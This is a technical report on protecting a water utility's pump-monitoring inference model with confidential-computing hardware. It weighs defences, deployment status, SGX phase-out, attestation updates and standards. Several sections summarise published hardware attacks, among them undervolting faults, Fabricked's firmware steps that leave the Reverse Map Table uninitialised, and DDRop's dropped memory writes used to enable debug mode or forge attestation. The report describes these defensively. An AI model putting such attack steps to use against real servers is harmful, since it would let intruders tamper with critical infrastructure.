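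An enclave can easily catch an impossible length in a reply from the kernel. A plausible but wrong reply, such as a false time or an old version of a file, is harder to catch unless the enclave has an independent way to check it. A library operating system passes many kinds of request to the kernel and needs to check the replies to each kind. An inference program that only receives signed readings and returns signed scores has far fewer replies to check.

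Confidential virtual machines are exposed to attack through the interrupts that the hypervisor delivers. In *HECKLER*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues injected interrupts whose handlers change the state of a running program. A hypervisor could use such a handler to corrupt a value without reading or writing protected memory itself. Later fixes have blocked attacks of this kind.

### Faults inside the processor

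Processors save energy by lowering their voltage when they can. In Plundervolt and two similar attacks, someone with administrator rights uses the same mechanism to lower the voltage slightly too far while an enclave is running. The processor does not crash, but some instructions give wrong results. *Minefield*, by Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, tested the instruction set of Intel-compatible processors and confirmed that multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, is the most vulnerable.

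According to Kogler and colleagues, no known undervolting attack could choose which bit changed or which instruction failed. Voltage changes are at least 57.8 microseconds apart, so faults occur at random over tens of thousands of processor cycles. Attackers typically had to repeat the victim's calculation millions of times.

This makes false trips on the pump easier to cause than missed faults. A single wrong score above 0.9 trips a healthy pump. To hide a failing bearing, the attacker would have to use random errors to push ten scores every second below the threshold, perhaps for hours.

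Intel responded with a microcode update that disables software control of the voltage, and attestation shows whether that control is off. VoltPillager bypasses the update on many processors by using extra hardware to send commands directly to the motherboard's voltage regulator.

Minefield protects against both routes by adding trap instructions to the enclave's code. These fail easily when the voltage is too low, and the enclave checks their results. With about three traps for every four ordinary instructions, Minefield stopped the known attacks in 99% of cases, with an average overhead of 148.4%. At that overhead, the pump's model would take about 18 ms instead of 7.3 ms. In the earlier time budget for a heavily loaded server, the total would rise from 95.9 ms to almost 107 ms, over the 100 ms limit.

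A neural network may allow a check that takes less computation. The enclave could apply Slalom's test for GPU results to its own multiplications, which would add only about 3% to the work in the earlier example of a 100-input layer. The test would not detect faults in the rest of the program.

Load value injection, disclosed in March 2020, reverses the direction of Foreshadow by planting data in an enclave during speculative execution instead of extracting it. The enclave briefly uses the planted value in place of its own. The processor later discards this work, so the final score is still correct, but the traces left behind can reveal secrets such as the signing key. Intel published a guide to recompiling programs with barrier instructions, which make the processor wait for the correct data but can slow a program considerably.

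AMD processors have had faults that a malicious host can trigger through software alone. *CacheWarp* describes how the host can discard a protected virtual machine's recent changes while they are still in the processor's cache, before they reach memory, so the virtual machine continues running with old values. An interposer that restores old ciphertext has much the same effect. AMD issued a microcode update for its Zen 3 processors and fixed the flaw in Zen 4.

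StackWarp affects every generation of AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It targets the stack pointer, which marks a program's current position in the stack, where the program keeps temporary values. The host uses an undocumented control bit to shift the pointer, so the program inside the virtual machine reads or overwrites the wrong value. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that an attacker could recover an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature.

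The affected products include AMD's EPYC Embedded processors, which an equipment maker might build into an edge server. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, but scheduled patches for two of the Embedded lines for April 2026. The attacker's code has to run on the same processor core as the virtual machine, so the researchers also suggest turning off hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core.

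### Malicious start-up firmware

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table to keep the hypervisor out of protected memory. A separate secure processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts. In *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), malicious start-up firmware stops the secure processor from filling in the table, and the processor does not detect the failure.

The attack uses the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware configures its routes each time the server starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the steps:

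1. The malicious firmware skips two calls that should lock the routing settings.
2. It changes the routes so that data meant for the Reverse Map Table goes to addresses reserved for hardware devices.
3. The secure processor writes the table's initial contents, but they never reach memory.
4. SEV-SNP reports a successful start, although the table is still uninitialised.

Researchers switched on debug mode in a virtual machine after it had passed attestation. Debug mode lets the hypervisor read and change protected memory. The researchers also forged attestation reports for a malicious virtual machine. On the pump's server, an intruder could change the constant in the model's last layer directly or present an altered model as the approved one.

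Fabricked worked every time and required no physical access. The intruder must replace the motherboard's firmware, but can sometimes do this remotely. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked breaks a protection that SEV-SNP was supposed to provide.

The team confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD published updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 in April 2026. The waterworks should reject attestation reports from older firmware, although an attacker with a Milan processor's root seed could still forge a report showing newer firmware.

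Other attacks suggest that the start-up process has deeper weaknesses. *RMPocalypse* describes how an attacker can corrupt the table while SEV-SNP is initialising it, gaining control over all its entries with one malicious write. *Mior* (2026) redirects the secure processor's reads and writes from memory to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the real protections remain uninitialised, so the host can again change protected memory and forge reports. Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

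### Memory that misleads the processor

The BadRAM attack makes two addresses refer to the same memory cells. A memory module reports its size to the processor when the server starts. If an attacker makes it report twice its real size, the processor uses addresses beyond the module's real capacity, and the module maps them to cells that already have another address. The processor guards the enclave's known address, but the attacker can reach the same cells through the other one. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up.

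Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer leaves the memory alone during start-up and changes two address lines later. The device costs under $50, according to Keysight (2025). On server SGX, it allowed attackers to read and write any enclave data in plaintext, so they could lower the pump's last-layer constant by exactly 1 instead of restoring an old value or scrambling a block. On SEV-SNP, they could falsify attestation. The device works only with DDR4 memory, because DDR5 sends addresses differently.

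In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed DDRop, an attack that works with DDR5 memory. When the processor sends a command to write new data, the interposer deliberately introduces an error into it. The memory module detects the error, discards the command and raises an alert. The interposer blocks the alert, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

The old ciphertext still decrypts normally because it is at the same address. As in the earlier replay example, the enclave would read Monday's healthy score instead of Friday's. Early SGX's write counter would detect the old value, but server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP have no equivalent.

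The parts for each DDRop device cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting assembly or development. The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, and its design is public. The attacker also needs control of the server's hypervisor and BIOS.

On TDX, DDRop takes over page tables by dropping memory writes. The attacker starts a trust domain, and the hypervisor supplies a memory page for that domain's page table. Intel's trusted module writes empty entries to the page, but DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. The old data decrypts to entries the attacker chose, which give the attacker's trust domain access to any physical address.

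The team then demonstrated two attacks:

- **Switching on debug mode.** This works only in TDX's default logical integrity mode. The victim's settings are encrypted with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random data. Each try has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit, and three tries succeed 87.5% of the time. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plain form and restore the original settings. On the pump's server, this would expose the key that signs the scores. The debug interface also allows writing, so an attacker could probably change the weights as well.
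- **Forging a launch measurement.** This works in both logical and cryptographic integrity modes, because the attacker changes only their own trust domain, whose data uses a key they can write with. They replace its measurement with that of an approved program, and Intel's module signs a valid report. The waterworks could then release the model key to a virtual machine that runs altered code, and accept its scores.

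Neither result applies directly to server SGX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop also works against server SGX, where an attacker can force the use of stale data because SGX there lacks freshness protection. Battering RAM, on DDR4, is still the clearest demonstration of an attacker changing data in server SGX at will. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes DDRop's effect on SEV-SNP as more limited than on TDX.

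### A guarded data centre and an unattended cabinet

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks such as DDRop from their threat models, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch for DDRop is possible. AMD also does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Plant owners therefore have to control physical access.

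An attacker needs control of the server's software and a few minutes of physical access to the machine. In a large data centre, different people usually have these two kinds of access. Guards and cameras also make a visit risky, and the attacker has to find the right server among thousands. But the pump's maintenance contractor has a login and a reason to open the cabinet, and may work alone.

De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that once the interposer is in place, the rest of the attack runs in software. A contractor could therefore install it months before a remote intruder uses it.

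The team warns that someone could also plant an interposer or swap a memory module while the server is in transit or being set up. An industrial server may pass through a distributor, a machine builder and a systems integrator before the waterworks receives it, and any of them could open the case.

However, someone alone with the pump has easier ways to do damage, such as loosening the sensor, wiring around the relay or disconnecting the motor. An interposer makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the tampering to stay hidden for months, or who wants a key to use from elsewhere. That attacker is more likely to be a well-resourced group preparing an attack than an angry contractor.

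### Defences against physical attacks

The available defences address different threats.

| Defence | Interposer in the waterworks' own server | Server outside its control posing as an approved one |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Can reveal that someone opened it | No effect |
| Start-up memory check | Stops BadRAM, but not Battering RAM or DDRop | No effect on a forged report |
| Proof of Cloud | No effect if someone at the approved site fits the interposer | Rejects a server outside the approved data centre |
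| TEE Anchor | No effect until the waterworks revokes the server's certificate | Rejects a server without the waterworks' certificate |

A seal helps only if someone inspects it before the attacker uses the interposer. If a technician visits once a year, a broken seal could go unnoticed for months. An alarm connected to the control centre gives a faster warning. Neither the seal nor the alarm can detect an interposer that was already inside when the server arrived, so the waterworks should inspect the memory sockets before sealing the case. It could also choose a server with memory soldered to the board, which leaves no socket for an interposer but makes repairs harder.

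Start-up checks can miss an attack because a device can behave normally until they finish. More frequent checks might not solve this, because an interposer that drops only selected writes could let every test write through.

A TEE's attestation report does not show where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines this report with a second one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the method checks that both reports come from the same machine. A verifier can then reject a valid TEE report from a server outside the provider's data centers.

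The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It does not yet support SEV-SNP because SEV-SNP lacks the necessary measurements of software loaded after launch. The method assumes that the provider would not attack its own servers, since the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company, but an unattended pumping station has no comparable provider to vouch for it.

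The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared register that links processors to physical locations. According to *TEE Anchor*, adding a server can require members to witness the process in person and approve it by majority vote. This suits organisations that do not trust one another, but it is a lot of work for a waterworks that wants to keep track of a few dozen servers.

Under TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the servers, here the waterworks, reads each processor's permanent identifier and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the TEE's evidence. The extra check took about 5 ms in tests on SGX and TDX. The certificate stays valid through firmware updates, which change the attestation keys but not the identifier. If a cabinet alarm goes off, the waterworks can revoke that server's certificate without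 waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel offers a similar endorsement, but only for SGX and TDX.

These certificates, like the list of approved processors, do not protect against an interposer in the pump's own server. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines and leaves physical security to the organisation.

The waterworks may therefore be better off running the model in its guarded control centre and sending the vibration data there. The pump would lose its scores whenever the network failed, but the conventional vibration switch would still protect it. If the model has to stay at the pumping station, the waterworks could give that server its own certificate and accept its key only for that pump's scores. An interposer there could then falsify only that pump's scores.

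## Where are enclaves used in critical infrastructure, and what hardware will last?

The waterworks has to buy, patch and eventually replace the pump's server, wherever it stands. The experience of other plants would help with those decisions, but most published work comes from laboratories.

### Pilots and prototypes

The closest case to a field trial comes from Antibes, a French city that worked with the software company SAP on machine learning in CCTV cameras. Gomez, Yu and Duverger (2023), in *Security for Distributed Machine Learning*, used a TEE on edge hardware to protect the intellectual property in motion-detection software and the privacy of the data.

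That aim reverses the roles in the pump example. A supplier that fears the customer might copy its model runs the verifier, keeps the model key and releases it only to an enclave it trusts. The customer gets a working product but no evidence of its own about what the product runs. To guard against tampering, the waterworks has to run the verifier itself. The hardware can be the same in both cases, so a waterworks that buys a protected model should ask the supplier for the measurement and the model's hash.

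The table sorts the Antibes project and the earlier examples by sector.

| Sector | System | Stage | What the TEE is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| City services | CCTV motion detection, Gomez and colleagues | Evaluation in a joint project with a city | Protecting intellectual property and private data |
| Water | Four-tank controller in SGX, Naseri and colleagues | Simulation | Protecting readings and commands from the cloud host |
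| Grid | Transformer monitoring on KingsGuard | Laboratory test | Stopping leaks of sensitive data |
| Manufacturing | PLC in TrustZone, Li and colleagues | Laboratory prototype | Protecting control logic and commands |
| Manufacturing | SGX and TDX timing tests with ABB | Laboratory measurements | Measuring delays |
| Transport | Drone control with RT-TEE | Simulation | Keeping flight control correct and on time |

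None of these is a system in regular use that protects a plant's inference from tampering. One may exist, since utilities and equipment makers publish little about their defences. But a waterworks that adopted this design now would have no published record of several years' use to learn from.

### SGX will end before many plants do

Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 11th generation of Core chips in 2021. Many industrial PCs use these processors, so a plant that wants SGX in a new machine generally has to buy a server chip.

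In October 2026, Intel announced that it will also drop SGX from its Xeon server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Security updates and support for existing SGX machines will continue into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*.

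Customers had little warning. When Intel introduced TDX in its fourth-generation Xeons, it described TDX as an addition to SGX, not a replacement, SecurityWeek reported. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) still presented SGX as a selling point of the Xeon 6+, which launched on 1 June 2026. The announcement came four months later. Intel cited the industry's preference for protecting whole virtual machines and did not mention security flaws.

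Suppose the waterworks installs a Diamond Rapids server in 2028 and keeps it for 15 years, which is not unusual for control equipment. If Intel's support ends in 2032, the server will spend its last 11 years without fixes for newly discovered flaws. Using TDX would probably only postpone the problem, since few server processors get updates for 15 years.

The waterworks should therefore plan to replace the server several times during the pump's life, and keep the rest of the system independent of it. The device in front of the PLC only has to check each score's signature, sequence number, model version and age. The verifier checks whether the signing key came from an SGX enclave or a TDX virtual machine, so a new type of server would require changes to the verifier but not to the PLC.

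Attestation can stop working while the processor still runs. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down its original service for checking SGX quotes. It offers a newer method, but many products that relied on the old service have passed their end of servicing. An enclave on a processor that supports only the old method still has its memory protection, but the waterworks can no longer verify its quotes through Intel.

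This most affects early SGX, which has the strongest memory protection of the designs compared earlier. Two of the speed tests described earlier used a Core i7-7700, which Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* no longer lists as supported. The guidance does list some 10th-generation Core chips, but a plant would have to buy them from remaining stock.

### Moving to TDX or Arm

Intel says every Xeon generation from the fourth onwards includes TDX. Moving to TDX would let the pump's model run on ordinary Linux, without Gramine or Occlum.

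In return, the waterworks has to maintain a larger TCB. Each fix to the guest's kernel changes the measurements the verifier should expect, so someone has to approve the new values. The waterworks could reduce this work by removing everything the model doesn't need, such as remote login and unused drivers. This would also leave an intruder fewer ways into the guest. The server also has to reach a verifier after every power cut, because TDX has no permanent sealing key.

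Most TDX processors are too large and expensive for a cabinet at a pumping station. Intel's list of supported platforms includes two possible exceptions, an embedded Xeon 6 series (the 6500P-B and 6700P-B) and a Core 200 family code-named Bartlett Lake. The Bartlett Lake entry repeats the values for the fifth-generation Xeons and gives no microcode version, so a buyer should ask Intel to confirm that these chips support TDX.

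A site that inspects products with cameras may also want a GPU. Intel's TDX Connect is meant to protect data passing between a confidential virtual machine and an accelerator such as a GPU. Intel said Xeon 6 supports it and expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed TDX Connect among Intel's planned additions, without a date.

Arm's TrustZone suits the small chips inside sensors and controllers, and tasks that need guaranteed processor time. It lacks remote attestation, so the device's maker has to add it. Arm CCA is closer to TDX but still too new for the waterworks' current plans. The waterworks could consider CCA for its next replacement.

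### How updates change attestation

When researchers find a serious flaw in SGX or TDX, Intel starts a process called TCB recovery, in which it releases fixes and new reference data that verifiers use to check which versions are current. A server without the fixes can then go from "up to date" to "out of date" even though nothing on it has changed.

Intel started five such recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, a period for which it lists 24 groups of flaws. Third-generation Xeons, which have SGX but not TDX, needed action for four of them. Most fourth-generation Xeons, which have both, needed action for 16, nine of which concerned only TDX. The difference is partly because TDX was new and researchers were examining it closely. Fixes have continued, and in August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity TDX flaw in some Xeon 6 processors.

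The amount of disruption depends on which component needs fixing:

| Component | What the waterworks has to do |
|---|---|
| Microcode, for SGX | Load it from the operating system, stop every enclave, update the recorded version and restart the enclaves. If the operating system doesn't support this, restart the server. |
| TDX module | Replace it while the server runs, if the hypervisor supports this. Otherwise, restart the server. |
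| Microcode that has to come with the BIOS | Install a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. |
| Start-up code in the BIOS | Install a new BIOS and do a full power-off restart. |

Six of the 16 fixes for fourth-generation Xeons needed a new BIOS. Plants rarely patch, because an update can interrupt production, and a BIOS update may also require a visit to the site. If the server's manufacturer stops releasing BIOS updates after a few years, the server will stay out of date even while Intel still supports the processor.

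Intel publishes its reference data in two editions. The "early" edition changes on the day Intel discloses a flaw, while the "standard" edition changes 12 months later. A verifier that doesn't specify an edition gets the standard one. Intel disclosed its latest set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so until 10 February 2027 such a verifier will classify an unpatched server as up to date.

In September 2024, Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, warned Intel that a cloud provider could delay fixes for a year after disclosure and its customers would have no way to tell. Intel now numbers its reference data so that a verifier can request a particular edition.

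The waterworks owns its server, so its main risk is wrongly believing that the server is up to date. If it services the server every March, another set of flaws, which Intel disclosed on 12 August 2025, would have stayed open for seven months, until March 2026. Early data would have shown the server as out of date during those months, but standard data never would have, because the March service came five months before the standard edition changed.

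A verifier that rejects every out-of-date server could cause an outage. If the power failed in December, the TDX server would restart, the verifier would withhold the model key, and the pump would have no scores until someone installed a BIOS update. The waterworks should probably use early data but decide, for each advisory, whether the server may keep running until its next service. For example, it might accept a flaw that only another tenant's virtual machine could exploit, because the pump's server has no other tenants. Intel provides software for setting these policies.

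### Attestation without an internet connection

To check a quote, the verifier needs the certificate for the processor's attestation key, Intel's reference data and the lists of revoked certificates. Intel supplies these files online, but many plants keep their control networks off the internet. Slides from Intel (2024) include PCCS, a service that keeps local copies of such files, among the parts of TDX attestation. A waterworks could use a local cache as follows:

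1. A computer outside the control network downloads the files from Intel.
2. Staff check Intel's signatures and carry the files across on a clean drive.
3. A cache inside the control network stores them.
4. A verifier on the same network attests the edge server, using only the cache.

An intruder who blocks the transfers can keep the verifier on old reference data, which still lists a flawed version as current. The verifier should therefore raise an alarm when the files pass their expiry dates. It also needs a clock that the intruder cannot set back.

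Intel's online service also changes. Intel planned to switch off two older versions of the service's interface on 13 May 2026, according to *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum. A waterworks that wrote its download program for one of those versions and never updated it would stop getting new files.

The local verifier also resolves a conflict with CISA's advice, which favors designs that push data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. Such designs work for a maintenance model that only displays its results on an engineer's screen. But attestation requires a challenge to reach the server, and the PLC needs a score before it can trip the pump. The model and verifier should therefore both be inside the control network, with only copies of the scores going out.

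### What the rules require

CISA's December 2025 guidance is voluntary, and none of its four principles calls for a TEE. It advises owners to keep an inventory of their AI components, record the inputs and outputs, and set limits for safe behaviour. It also advises them to ask suppliers how AI is built into their products and whether operators can switch it off. CISA notes that current international AI standards are aimed mostly at ordinary IT systems, which leaves few standards for plants.

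The guidance refers readers to an earlier information sheet on AI data security, which does mention enclaves. In it, NSA (2025) and five partner agencies recommend ten practices for protecting data, including one to "provide secure enclaves for data processing" so that information stays unaltered during computation. The recommendation does not specify which kind of enclave to use or how to attest it. Following the sheet is also voluntary for plants.

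IEC 62443-4-2 is an international standard for the security of industrial components. It covers host devices, network devices, embedded devices and applications, and requires manufacturers to follow a secure development process (ISA Security Compliance Institute, 2019). It also requires software and information integrity, which seems close to what the pump needs.

Manufacturers can try to meet that requirement with much simpler tools. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that builds Linux for industrial equipment, counts the requirement as met in its own assessment because its system includes AIDE, a program that can detect changes to critical files. AIDE would detect an edit to the pump's model file on disk. But an intruder who controls the kernel can hide the edit from AIDE, or from any other file check that runs on that kernel. On CIP's reading, a product could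 therefore meet the requirement and still be open to the attack that SGX was designed to stop.

Other parts of the standard cover start-up and roots of trust, the keys or hardware that other security checks depend on. One requirement covers roots of trust that belong to the plant's owner, which would suit a waterworks that signs its own models. CIP lists its work on start-up integrity as still in progress. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment, would revise the clauses on physical tampering, roots of trust and start-up. A TEE can help meet these requirements, but manufacturers can also meet them with secure boot and a separate security chip.

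Unlike the guidance and the standard, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is law. Its main duties apply from December 2027, when manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU must protect data, commands and programs from unauthorised changes, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The Act lets manufacturers choose the technology, so it does not require a TEE. A five-year support period would cover only a third of the server's 15-year life in the earlier example.

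### Cheaper protection

Four cheaper measures protect parts of the same path.

Signing the model is the simplest protection. The waterworks signs each approved model file, and the inference program checks the signature and version before loading it. This costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware.

Secure boot checks the server's software as the server starts. Beginning with the firmware, each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it, up to the kernel. If an intruder replaces the kernel on disk, the server won't start unless they can also sign the replacement.

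A TPM, the security chip that Proof of Cloud relies on, records what started instead of blocking it. For each component, the TPM updates a stored value:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

This works much like the chain of hashes behind MRENCLAVE, but it covers the whole server. The waterworks can lock the model key to the expected final value, so a server that starts with an altered kernel cannot decrypt the model. Legitimate kernel updates also change the value, so staff have to lock the key to the new value after each one. Intel (2026) lists a related feature, Trusted Execution Technology, separately from SGX and TDX. It starts a system in a measured environment.

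Network separation keeps most intruders from reaching the server. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (Zemskov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recommends isolation and segmentation as the first layer of defence for manufacturing systems, with tools such as firewalls, proxies and one-way links. It also warns that employees can often reach the hardware itself, which firewalls can't prevent.

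| Measure | Someone alters the model file | Someone replaces the kernel on disk | An intruder controls the running kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model | Detects the change when the model loads | No effect | No effect |
| Secure boot | No effect | Refuses to start the server | No effect |
| TPM | Withholds the model key if the recorded values include the file | Withholds the model key | No effect |
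| Network separation | Keeps out many remote intruders | Keeps out many remote intruders | Makes this harder to achieve |
| SGX enclave | Detects the change if the enclave checks the file's hash | No effect on the protected memory | Prevents direct changes to code and weights |

The last column shows what protection an enclave adds for its extra cost. The first three measures stop helping once an intruder breaks into the kernel while the server is running, for example through a flaw in its remote-maintenance software. The intruder can then change the weights in memory without changing the TPM's recorded values.

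How much an enclave helps the waterworks depends on what the score controls. If the score only tells an engineer which pump to inspect next, signed models, secure boot and a separate network are probably enough. If it can trip the pump and several outside companies have remote access to the server, an enclave adds protection that the cheaper measures don't provide. Even then, the cheaper measures should come first, because an enclave doesn't protect the rest of the plant. Zemskov and colleagues describe a study in which altered PLC settings kept a water system's pumps off and left a tank empty. An enclave around the vibration model would not have prevented that, but a firewall in front of the PLC might have.
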